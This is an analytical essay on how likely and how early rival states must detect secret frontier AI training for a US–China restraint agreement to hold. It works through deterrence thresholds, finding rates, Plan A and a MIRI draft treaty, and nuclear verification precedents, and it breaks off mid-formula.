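# How likely and how early secret AI training must be detected for mutual restraint to hold

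## What restraint between AI rivals would require each side to know

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which rival states, in practice the United States and China, both keep their most advanced AI development below an agreed level. No outside authority can force either state to comply, so the arrangement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each state prefers to comply given what it expects the other to do. That preference depends largely on detection. A state that could secretly train a stronger system and finish before its rival noticed would have a good reason to try, and the rival, knowing this, would have a good reason not to sign.

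Analysts disagree about how good detection would have to be. Some think a moderate chance of being caught is enough to deter a government. Others think timing matters more, because a discovery helps only if it leaves enough months to act, and the time available may be shrinking. The most pessimistic analysts doubt that rivals would keep to a deal under any detection system states could realistically build.

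### Training runs and ways to limit them

A large AI model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The computer takes a batch of text, predicts what comes next, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this many times. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the best in the world. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs.

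Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses for its count. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would need 59 days, or about four months at half speed, which is more realistic. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use up to 70 megawatts, before cooling and networking. The chips must also exchange results constantly as the parameters change, so developers normally put them close together and connect them with very fast links. A rival could therefore look for a large amount of specialized hardware in one place, with a large power supply,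 running for months.

An observer who can tell that a data center is busy may still be unable to tell whether it is training a model. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a lab uses the same chips to serve customers (inference), to make its models stronger and to make them safer. These uses can look much alike from the outside.

The information each side needs about the other depends on what the two promise. Under a cap on training FLOP, neither side may put more than a fixed number of operations into a model, so each must be able to count the operations that go into the other's models, wherever the chips are. A pause stops work on stronger models while existing ones go on serving customers, so each side must be able to tell training from ordinary use. Under a licence, developers need prior approval to start a run above a certain size, and the rival needs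 either a seat on the approving body or some reason to trust it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a looser form called pacing, in which developers have an incentive to shift chips and people toward applications or safer research if automated AI research passes a danger threshold. To check that from abroad, a rival would need inside knowledge of how a company divides its resources, which a competitor is unlikely to share.

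### Why each side is tempted

The basic problem fits in a two-by-two table.

| | China holds back | China advances in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | Both avoid the danger and expense of a race and keep their relative positions. Second-best outcome for each. | China takes the lead while the US stands still. Best for China, worst for the US. |
| **The US advances in secret** | The US takes the lead while China stands still. Best for the US, worst for China. | A race in all but name. Third-best for each. |

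Both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gan builds a formal version in which a mutual pause raises both countries' payoffs, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs without changing who is ahead. Each is still tempted to advance in secret. Even where monitoring is good enough to support cooperation, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so both governments will race if each expects the other to.

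Gan assumes these payoffs rather than measuring them, and the ranking in the table is open to dispute. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten everyone no matter who built it. A government that believed this would rank a secret lead last, because it would expect the superintelligence to kill its own people too. It would then have no reason to cheat, and detection would matter much less. But each side would have to know what the other believes, and beliefs are harder to inspect than data centers. Even Scher and colleagues expect Beijing and Washington each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

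Detection makes it harder for either side to reach its best outcome, which is to train in secret while the other holds back. How likely detection must be for restraint to hold depends on how much a side gains by cheating successfully compared with what it loses if caught.

### The timing condition

A discovery also has to come early enough. Suppose one state secretly begins a training effort above the agreed limit. Its *breakout time* is the time from the start until the effort gives an advantage that the rival can no longer undo. The *detection delay* runs from the start until the rival has a finding it believes, which may be well after the first odd satellite picture. *Response time* runs from that finding until the rival's answer takes effect, whether through sanctions, sabotage or a restart of its own program. *Warning time* is the breakout time minus the detection delay.

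For restraint to be safe, detection delay plus response time must be shorter than breakout time. Put the other way round, warning time must exceed response time. With invented numbers, in months:

```
Month   0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9    10   11   12
        |--- detection delay 5 --|- response time 4 -|-- margin 3 --|
                                 |--------- warning time 7 ---------|
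        |---------- response window 8 ----------|
        |-------------------- breakout time 12 ---------------------|
```

The rival believes its finding at month 5, and its response takes effect at month 9, three months before the secret effort would have finished at month 12. The *response window*, breakout time minus response time, closes at month 8, and a response to any later finding comes too late. If detection takes nine months instead of five, the response takes effect at month 13, one month too late. It is also a month late if detection still takes five months but breakout time falls from 12 months to eight. Better surveillance, a faster response or a slower breakout can each satisfy the condition.

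In practice nobody knows these numbers in advance. A secret effort might come to light in its second month or never, so analysts speak of a detection probability, the chance that the rival finds it within the response window. A state that discovers an effort usually does not know when it began. An effort found in month 5 might look like one in month 1 or month 8, and a nervous government will assume the worst. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. He subtracts the delay in carrying out a response to get what he calls the follower's response window, but he simply assumes the leader's window. The 12 months is also a scenario assumption, and it may understate the breakout time because catching up does not yet give the follower an irreversible advantage.

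### Two proposals

The more permissive of the two best-developed proposals is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on July 9. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and start again in 2040. Each side first declares its computing infrastructure and all new training stops, according to an unofficial digest on the forum LessWrong, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. Training later resumes under "total research transparency": companies publish their algorithms and training methods but keep the model weights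 closed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the checks. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors may inspect. Both then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. The group expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located and calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. New data centers would be built where the rival could seize them if the deal collapsed, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia.

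The MIRI team's draft is stricter and reads like a treaty. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 FLOP. The main cap is below the compute used to train some models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster rule would make an illegal run on unmonitored hardware very slow. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using supply-chain records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The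 draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because the FLOP needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, and a fixed cap would soon permit dangerous models. Penalties start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with the disruption of a violator's AI projects. The halt might last decades. The team calls its thresholds best guesses and accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

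Both proposals leave large numbers of chips running, and even perfect surveillance would not help against a state that quits openly and then breaks out faster than others can respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this worry. They write that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might stretch breakout to a decade or more, but they keep the hardware so that people can go on using today's AI, and rely on verification and enforcement. The problem is worse for Kokotajlo, because Plan A lets the stock of chips grow. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that states racing again after a collapse might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. This is why he proposes data centers in Mongolia and Canada or, alternatively, kill switches held by the rival. The plan's weakest point is probably its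 assumption that a government would hand its rival the means to destroy its most valuable industry. Plan A itself puts the odds of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert effort under Plan A would both stay hidden and move fast enough below 10%, and concludes that no government would find it worthwhile. A commenter on the group's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing and cheating even if the secret project failed. That is a good argument that China would sign, but a weaker one that it would cheat, since complying would also slow America and discovery would put that slowdown at risk. But cheating endangers the slowdown only if discovery is likely and the other side would act on it. Where neither is true, a government could take a 10% chance at a decisive lead with little risk.

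### Where governments stand

Actual diplomacy is far from either text. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general), with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel might shorten response time a little, since a government with a finding would know whom to call, but it would not shorten detection delay.

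Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The understanding covers how armies use AI but does not limit how powerful AI may become. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...*.

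Plan A would begin with the US and Chinese governments running the chip supply together, but the two countries are moving apart on chips. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own supply. As of late November 2026, the two governments had announced no limit on training of any size and no arrangement for checking activity in each other's data centers.

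## The view that a moderate chance of being caught is enough

A government tempted to train AI in secret can hold back even if it thinks discovery is unlikely, as long as it would gain little from success and lose a lot if caught.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example, ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, while one who rides without a ticket pays the fine only if an inspector appears. Riding free therefore stops saving money on average once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, checking one trip in twenty would be enough. The transport company can keep checks rare because it can make the fine large. Two rival states have less freedom to raise the penalty, because in the models below the penalty for cheating is a return to racing, which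 also hurts the state that imposes it.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose one state complies and the other considers cheating. Three outcomes matter to the second state. Keeping the agreement is worth C to it. Cheating and completing a breakout that the rival does not answer is worth T. If it cheats and the rival finds the effort within the response window, the rival restarts its own program and both are in an open race, which is worth R. The state likes T best and R least. If q is the detection probability, then:

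```
cheating is worth, on average      (1 − q) × T  +  q × R
cheating fails to pay when         (1 − q) × T  +  q × R  ≤  C
which rearranges to                q  ≥  (T − C) / (T − R)
```

The fraction in the last line is the *deterrence threshold*, the lowest detection probability at which a government expects to do no better by cheating than by complying. It depends only on where the government ranks restraint on a scale from a race to an unanswered breakout. If restraint is three quarters of the way up that scale, the threshold is 25%, and if it is a tenth of the way up, the threshold is 90%. An analyst therefore needs to estimate only this relative position, not the absolute value the government puts on each outcome, though even the relative position is hard to estimate.

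Arms controllers have long used this formula. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspections in the early 1960s. In Avenhaus's version for a treaty such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state complies if the chance of detection exceeds the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a detected one. Here the gain is T − C and the loss is C − R, so his threshold is the same fraction.

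Total certainty is unobtainable, according to the preface of Krass's study of verification for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the political question is how much verification is enough. Experience also gives the moderate view some support. Inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of a textbook on verification. But many of them may never have wanted to cheat, so their compliance is weak evidence about what deters a state that does.

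### A worked example

Gan builds the payoffs up from what a government might care about. For each country, Y is the value of surviving apart from any question of power, and Z is the additional value of controlling the strategic outcome. Under restraint or in an open race, a country expects to hold a share χ of that control, while a successful breakout gives it all. Active development costs c, and pausing costs d. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, and its probability is p0 if both sides hold back, p1 if one advances and p2 if both do. The formulas are:

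```
C = (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d
T = (1 − p1)(Y + Z)  − c
R = (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c
```

For his example he sets Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 1/2, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with catastrophe risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. That gives:

```
C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

threshold = (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32%
```

A government with these values would stay out of a secret effort even if it had a two-in-three chance of succeeding. Success would leave it only 0.7 better off than under restraint, while discovery would leave it 1.5 worse off. Cheating offers less gain than one might expect because restraint already gives each side half of the control at little risk and expense.

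Gan assumed these values, and changing one input in his formulas at a time shows how much the 32% depends on them.

| Change to the example | T | C | R | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Control is worth twice as much (Z = 8) | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 50% |
| The value of control grows without limit | – | – | – | 70% |
| The cheater's share of control is 40%, not half | 3.2 | 2.14 | 0.76 | 43% |
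| An open race carries a 20% catastrophe risk, not 40% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 44% |
| A lone secret effort carries a 30% risk, not 20% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 12% |

As control becomes more valuable, all three payoffs rise, but T rises fastest. In the limit, where only control counts, a government expects 80% of Z from a breakout (all of the control, with an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy it), 45% from restraint and 30% from a race. The threshold is then 35/50, or 70%. Even a government obsessed with power would not need near-certain detection to be deterred, because it wants to survive to use that power and a race is riskier than restraint.

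This also means the result depends heavily on how dangerous governments think AI races are. If a government thinks an open race is no riskier than a lone secret effort, its threshold rises to 44%. If it also values control at 8, the threshold is 66%, which is no longer a moderate chance. Greater fear lowers the threshold. If a government thinks a lone effort carries the same 40% risk as an open race, T falls to 2.2, below the value of restraint, so cheating is worse than restraint even if nobody ever finds out. The thresholds are lowest for governments that are already frightened, which are also the most likely to sign.

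### From a probability to a finding rate

To turn the threshold into a demand on monitoring, Gan supposes that true findings arrive at random at a steady rate of m per month while a state is cheating. This is the *finding rate*. In any short interval the chance of a finding is m times the length of the interval, and the chance of no finding at all in a window of w months is exp(−mw). The detection probability is the remainder:

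```
detection probability       q = 1 − exp(−m × w)
rate needed for deterrence  m = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w
with Gan's numbers          m = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / 12 = 0.383 / 12 = 0.032 a month
```

At a detection rate of 0.032 a month, the average wait for detection is 31 months, more than twice the 12-month window. This rate still deters because detection may come early, and a secret effort runs about a 3% risk of it each month. With control worth 8, the required rate is 0.058 a month, an average wait of 17 months. In the limiting case of a 70% chance of detection within the window, it is 0.100 a month, an average wait of ten months.

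The window corresponds to the "critical time" in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a mathematical study of inspections. The required rate of findings is inversely proportional to the length of the window. For a six-month window it is 0.064 findings a month, and it rises if the window shrinks during a pause.

The assumption of a steady detection rate is probably the least realistic part of this step. A secret effort may produce few clues while a small team plans it and many once thousands of chips are running. If the clues come mostly late, the average rate over the whole effort overstates the chance of catching it early enough. Construction or large chip purchases could instead produce the most clues in the first months, in which case the average rate would understate that chance.

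Surprise can provide some of the deterrent effect without more monitoring. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes up the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) aim of deterring violations "by the risk of early detection". In one example, an inspector checks a facility thoroughly at the end of a period and can visit it once before then, on one of three dates. If the period is a year and the dates are the ends of the first three quarters, a violation that begins on January 1 would last 12 months without the extra visit. If the inspector picks the date of that visit at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a violator who chooses the best starting date can expect only about five and a half months before detection. In this model, the violator's gain grows with every undetected month, and cheating is not worthwhile when the expected gain before detection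 is less than the penalty.

The same random schedule is the inspector's best choice whether or not it deters cheating. A government could therefore plan its inspections well without knowing its rival's payoffs, although it would need to know them to judge whether it had inspected enough. But the example assumes a known building and a final inspection that misses nothing, and an undeclared data center has no year-end inspection.

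### What each side will pay

Monitoring costs money, and in Gan's game both governments must agree to it. Each pays η × m in advance, where η is the cost of one unit of finding rate. A government signs only if restraint minus this bill is still better than the race it would face without an agreement. That puts an upper limit on the finding rate:

```
C − η × m ≥ R,   so   m ≤ (C − R) / η = 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 a month
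```

The 0.032 needed for deterrence is below this limit, so a deal is possible. Monitoring at 0.032 costs each country 0.86, more than half of its gain of 1.5 from cooperating. Monitoring at the upper limit gives a 49% chance of finding a secret effort within 12 months, so these two governments would pay for about an even chance of detection at most. If monitoring cost twice as much, the limit would fall to 0.028, below the level needed for deterrence, and they would not sign.

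The 27 is a chosen number like the others, and it covers only resources. Gan points out that his game omits the security risk of being monitored, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have stressed. The openness that assures a rival of a state's compliance can also endanger that state's security. For a data center full of model weights and trade secrets, that risk might well outweigh the inspectors' salaries. A government that took it into account would accept less monitoring than the formula allows.

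### When the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other

The game above happens once. The theory of repeated games gives a still more lenient answer, on the assumption that the two states deal with each other indefinitely and that punishment lasts. Let T, C and R now be payoffs per month. A cheater collects T in each of the k months before its rival notices, and R in every month after that, because the rival never goes back to restraint. Governments care somewhat less about later months, so a payoff one month ahead counts for a fraction δ of the same payoff today. This fraction is the *discount factor*. Adding up the months gives:

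```
complying for ever               C / (1 − δ)
cheating, with discovery after k months
                                 [(1 − δ^k) × T + δ^k × R] / (1 − δ)
cheating fails to pay when       δ^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)
```

The right-hand side is the same threshold as before, but the left-hand side is now the discount factor raised to the detection delay instead of the detection probability. With the 32% threshold from the worked example and δ = 0.99, cheating is not worthwhile even if detection takes 114 months (nine and a half years). A very impatient government, with δ = 0.95, would still comply if it expected discovery within 22 months.

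Nine and a half years is not a credible detection standard for AI, because the formula assumes that the deceived side can still start a race after that long, and that the race will be worth as little to the cheater as it would have been at the outset. A decisive breakout removes the option of starting a race. In Gan's game, a late breakout is final and no punishment can follow it.

The repeated version suits violations whose benefits build up gradually and which the other side can match. One example might be a company that trains somewhat above the cap to improve a commercial product, since the rival could raise its own limit in reply. Repetition may still help with the larger danger. Gan suggests that regular renewals could make agreement easier because each side would have more future cooperation to lose, but he does not solve that game.

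### A second model, from a hardware proposal

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also conclude that imperfect detection can hold an agreement together. They are interested in AI chips that carry a tamper-resistant processor, which could prove to a foreign government what the chip has been doing. Their model asks whether two powers that share such a system would stay in it. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and use three other quantities. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race, compared with cooperation. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides. P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect. Losing the race is worth zero, and so is a catastrophe. Cheating fails to pay when:

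```
U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1
```

Aarne and Petrie suppose that U(W), the value of winning, is at most 1.5 and that P(doom) is at least 10%. For the second figure they draw on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk must be higher if nobody coordinates. With these values, U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is at most 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cheating is not worthwhile as long as P(W|D), the chance of winning after cheating, is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. A government would need odds of about three to one in its favor. They consider such odds unlikely, since quick detection would keep the first cheater's chances close to even.

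Detection affects this model only through P(W|D), so comparing the 0.74 with a detection probability takes one more assumption. Suppose that a cheater has an even chance of winning the race if its rival catches it in time, and is certain to win otherwise. Then P(W|D) equals 1 − q/2, and 0.74 corresponds to a detection probability of 52%. The threshold formula gives the same answer with T = 1.35, C = 1 and R = 0.675. Under this assumption, Aarne and Petrie's model requires considerably better detection than the 32% in the earlier example.

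| U(W) | P(doom) | Highest P(W\|D) at which cheating fails to pay | Detection probability this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 89% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 | 51% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 0.44 | none is enough |

Raising the value of victory, U(W), from 1.5 to 2 increases the required detection probability from about half to almost nine tenths. Aarne and Petrie say that the result is quite sensitive to U(W) and that defection becomes extremely tempting from about 2 upwards, unless P(doom) is also much higher. In the last row, an even chance of winning a race is better than cooperation, so even instant detection would not help. With P(doom) at 10%, this happens once U(W) passes about 2.2.

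Aarne and Petrie estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They settle on 1.5 by assuming that governments care a good deal about keeping what they have and much less about gaining more. That seems a fair description of many governments at most times. The assumption is less safe for leaders who believe that AI could permanently end a rivalry in their favor.

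In the model, cheating is also not worthwhile above a certain level of danger, however good the cheater's odds are. Aarne and Petrie give this cutoff as P(doom) above 1/U(W), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). For U(W) = 1.5 the correct cutoff is 33% instead of 67%, so the agreement holds at a lower risk than they claim. They also count defeat by a rival as no better than the end of the world, though they concede that a government would prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Accounting for this preference weakens their case, because it makes a race, and therefore cheating, more attractive.

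### What both models take for granted

In both models the analyst picks the payoffs. Two rivals will also have different payoffs, so a single detection standard won't fit both. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute at the IAEA, where administrators wanted one technical standard for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". If a 30% chance of being caught were enough to deter the US but China required 60%, an agreement that gave each government a 45% chance of catching the other would restrain only the US.

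Both models also assume that the two sides prefer mutual restraint to racing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cautions that verification cannot create that preference where it does not exist, and the last row of the table above gives a numerical example. This limit applies to every form of monitoring, so it counts no more against a moderate standard than against a strict one.

Both models assume that findings are true and that the other side believes them. Avenhaus shows how to allow for false findings. Suppose that monitoring wrongly accuses a compliant state with probability α, and that a false accusation harms it by f. Compliance is then worth less, and the threshold rises from (T − C)/(T − R) to (T − C + αf)/(T − R). In the example with the 32% threshold, a 20% chance of a false alarm raises the threshold to 39% if the false alarm hurts half as much as a true finding, and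 to about 45% if it hurts almost as much. More sensitive monitoring can therefore be counterproductive if it mostly adds false alarms.

False alarms create a second difficulty, this time for the monitor. If it is sure that its rival is complying, further checks bring only the trouble of false alarms, so it is tempted to stop checking, which then tempts the rival to cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to credibly announce its inspection plan in advance. The governments in Gan's model achieve something similar by paying for the monitoring up front. A real agreement would need an equivalent, such as a permanent inspectorate whose budget does not shrink after a few quiet years.

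The most important assumption is that timely detection undoes the cheater's gain. In Gan's game, a discovered cheater falls back to R, as if it had never had a head start. In Aarne and Petrie's model, quick detection returns the race to nearly even odds. But a discovered state would still have its new chips, its trained staff and perhaps a partly trained model. If this left it halfway between R and T, at 2.1 in the worked example, the threshold would be 0.7/1.1, or 64%. The threshold would also be 64% if discovery returned the cheater to R but the rival acted on only half of its findings. If the cheater kept enough to be at 2.5 or above, no detection probability would deter it.

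Whether a government would act on a violation it detected is a separate question, and some analysts are fairly optimistic that it would. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that leaders who worry enough about AI to restrain their own developers would probably also worry enough to enforce the agreement. That argument is good when the agreement is signed, but weaker ten years later, after a change of leadership, or for a government that welcomed a pause mainly because it was behind in AI.

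Earlier critics of arms control made a similar complaint about the whole approach. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that verification standards in the era of the US–Soviet SALT treaties were too relaxed, partly because officials assumed that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations and that being able to observe was much the same as being able to detect cheating. The first complaint does not apply to the threshold formula, which requires a particular probability of detection. The second does, because the 32% refers to findings that the other government believes, and observing a building is not yet such a finding.

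### Deterrence without assurance

Even if every assumption holds, a government may dislike what the threshold permits. At a detection probability of 32%, a secret effort that a rival starts anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Gan makes this point himself and separates deterrence from a stricter aim. An *assurance standard* limits the chance that a secret effort succeeds. If b is the highest chance of success a government will tolerate, it needs exp(−mw) to be no more than b, and so:

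```
m = ln(1/b) / w
```

Keeping the chance b that secret training goes undetected for 12 months to 10% requires a finding rate of 0.192 a month, which means an average wait of about five months. This is six times the rate needed for deterrence in the worked example. In that example, keeping b below 68% requires a higher rate than deterrence does.

People who think deterrence is enough can reply that the 68% chance of success doesn't matter, because a government that has weighed the risks and gains will not start the effort. That is correct within the model, but in practice the other side can only guess how its rival weighs them. Suppose there is one chance in five that the rival will cheat whatever the monitoring, because its leaders value control far more than anyone thought or underrate the risk of discovery. The overall chance of a successful breakout is then 0.2 × 68%, or about 14%,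 at the deterrence threshold, compared with 2% under the 10% standard.

The stricter standard also protects against misjudging the rival. Holding b at 10% means a detection probability of 90%, which is above every threshold in the two tables except where racing beats restraint anyway, so a government that achieved it would not need to know whether Z is 4 or 8. In the worked example, however, the most that either country will pay for is 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate a secret effort still succeeds about half the time. Both would pay for the 10% standard only if monitoring cost about 7.8 per unit instead of 27. The governments in Gan's model value monitoring only because it keeps the other side compliant, and one that feared a successful breakout above all else would presumably pay more.

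## The view that warning time decides and that it shrinks

A detection probability of 32% or 90% means little without a deadline for detection. The worked example used a fixed deadline of 12 months. Analysts who put timing first think the deadline matters more than the probability, and that for AI the deadline probably gets shorter with every month an agreement lasts.

### How arms controllers set their time limits

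The Reagan administration called its standard *effective verification*. If the other side exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, verification had to reveal this in time for a response. Paul Nitze, the president's special adviser on arms control, explained the standard in a speech on December 15, 1987, a week after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range missiles. A declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), contains a copy of the speech.

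Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, had any hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But to turn a hidden missile into a usable force, the Soviets would have to test it, train troops to fire it and maintain bases for it, and the United States could detect all of that.

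Nitze based his time limit on the visible steps between hiding a weapon and being able to use it, not on a set number of months. A newspaper clipping in the same CIA file describes a dispute in the Pentagon over whether the treaty let Moscow keep a substantial hidden force. Nitze's reasoning also applies poorly to AI. Developers test a model in the buildings where they trained it, and the model needs no troops or launch sites. The most visible steps, buying chips and building data centers, come before training, and a state may have taken them legally.

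The IAEA has put numbers on timeliness. Its inspectors watch nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build bombs, and they start from a "significant quantity", the amount from which a state might be able to make one: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The next step is to estimate how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. This *conversion time* assumes a state that has prepared everything else, with its plants built, its processes tested and the bomb's other components finished. Detection should then take about as long as conversion. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

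| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The glossary also lists the detection probabilities inspectors use to plan how much material to sample: 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". In the 2022 edition, the IAEA defines detection time as the time available to detect a step toward a bomb, instead of the longest delay it will accept.

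The numbers come from an expert group that advised the agency in 1977 and called them provisional guidelines, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). He finds the 7–10 days realistic, since Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, but he is puzzled that the detection goal for the same material is a month. He argues that even detection within ten days would leave no time for diplomatic pressure, or for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council.

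His complaint fits the timing condition. If detection takes as long as conversion, the warning time is zero, and for plutonium metal, detection would come about three weeks after conversion. Goals like these may still deter a state that fears exposure, but they give nobody time to stop it.

### The year that negotiators wanted from Iran

The 2015 Iran deal allowed time for a response. Negotiators defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to produce 25 kilograms of uranium enriched above 90%, enough for one weapon. *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*, in Arms Control Today, puts breakout time before the deal at two to three months and the Obama administration's goal at a year. JTA (2015) reported that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz promised a breakout time of at least a year for at least the next ten years.

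The one-year breakout standard began as an estimate of how long a response would take. About a year before it became official policy, Gary Samore, a former White House adviser on weapons of mass destruction, said that a year's notice would leave "more than enough time to destroy the facility". Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* traces the standard to about that time. Center for American Progress' *Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015) says that within the year governments would have to establish whether Iran was trying to build a bomb, choose diplomatic, economic or military measures, and carry them out. The 12 months had to cover both the delay before detection and the response, but officials chose the year as a round number they judged sufficient and did not calculate it from measurements of each step.

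Critics disputed that judgment. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and two co-authors argued in an op-ed reposted by Derasat that US intelligence might need months to validate a first sign of cheating. The Washington Institute pointed out that a one-year breakout time also depends on noticing when Iran begins to cheat, and that disputes over violations of past agreements had bogged down in endless discussion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2015) objected to treating enough material for one bomb as the endpoint of breakout. It argued that a state with only that much material could not prove its bomb worked without using it up in a test. A later endpoint would make the real breakout time longer.

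Iran's one-year breakout time was also going to shrink. In April 2015 President Obama told NPR that after 13 to 15 years Iran might have centrifuges so fast that breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero", as quoted in Endtime's *State Dep't Clarifies Obama's 'Muddled' Words on Iran Nuclear Breakout Time*. The State Department said he had been describing a future without a deal, an explanation that Israel National News did not accept. The negotiators had anticipated the problem. Under the American text, Iran had to keep its research on better centrifuges slow enough during the first ten years to preserve the one-year breakout time, as Common Dreams (2015) noted.

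### Why a halted leader has more time than its lead suggests

Nobody has negotiated a breakout time for AI, but Gan has calculated how one might vary. In his scenario, two countries pause when the leader is six months ahead, and the follower then secretly resumes work. He defines breakout time as the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's frozen models.

The follower moves forward through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it weakens as the follower gets closer and has less to learn from the leader. Let a be the monthly progress from own research, δ the share that diffusion closes and G the gap, which is G0 at the start:

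```
gap closed in a month                 a + δ × G
lead, at the follower's usual speed   G0 / (a + δ × G0)
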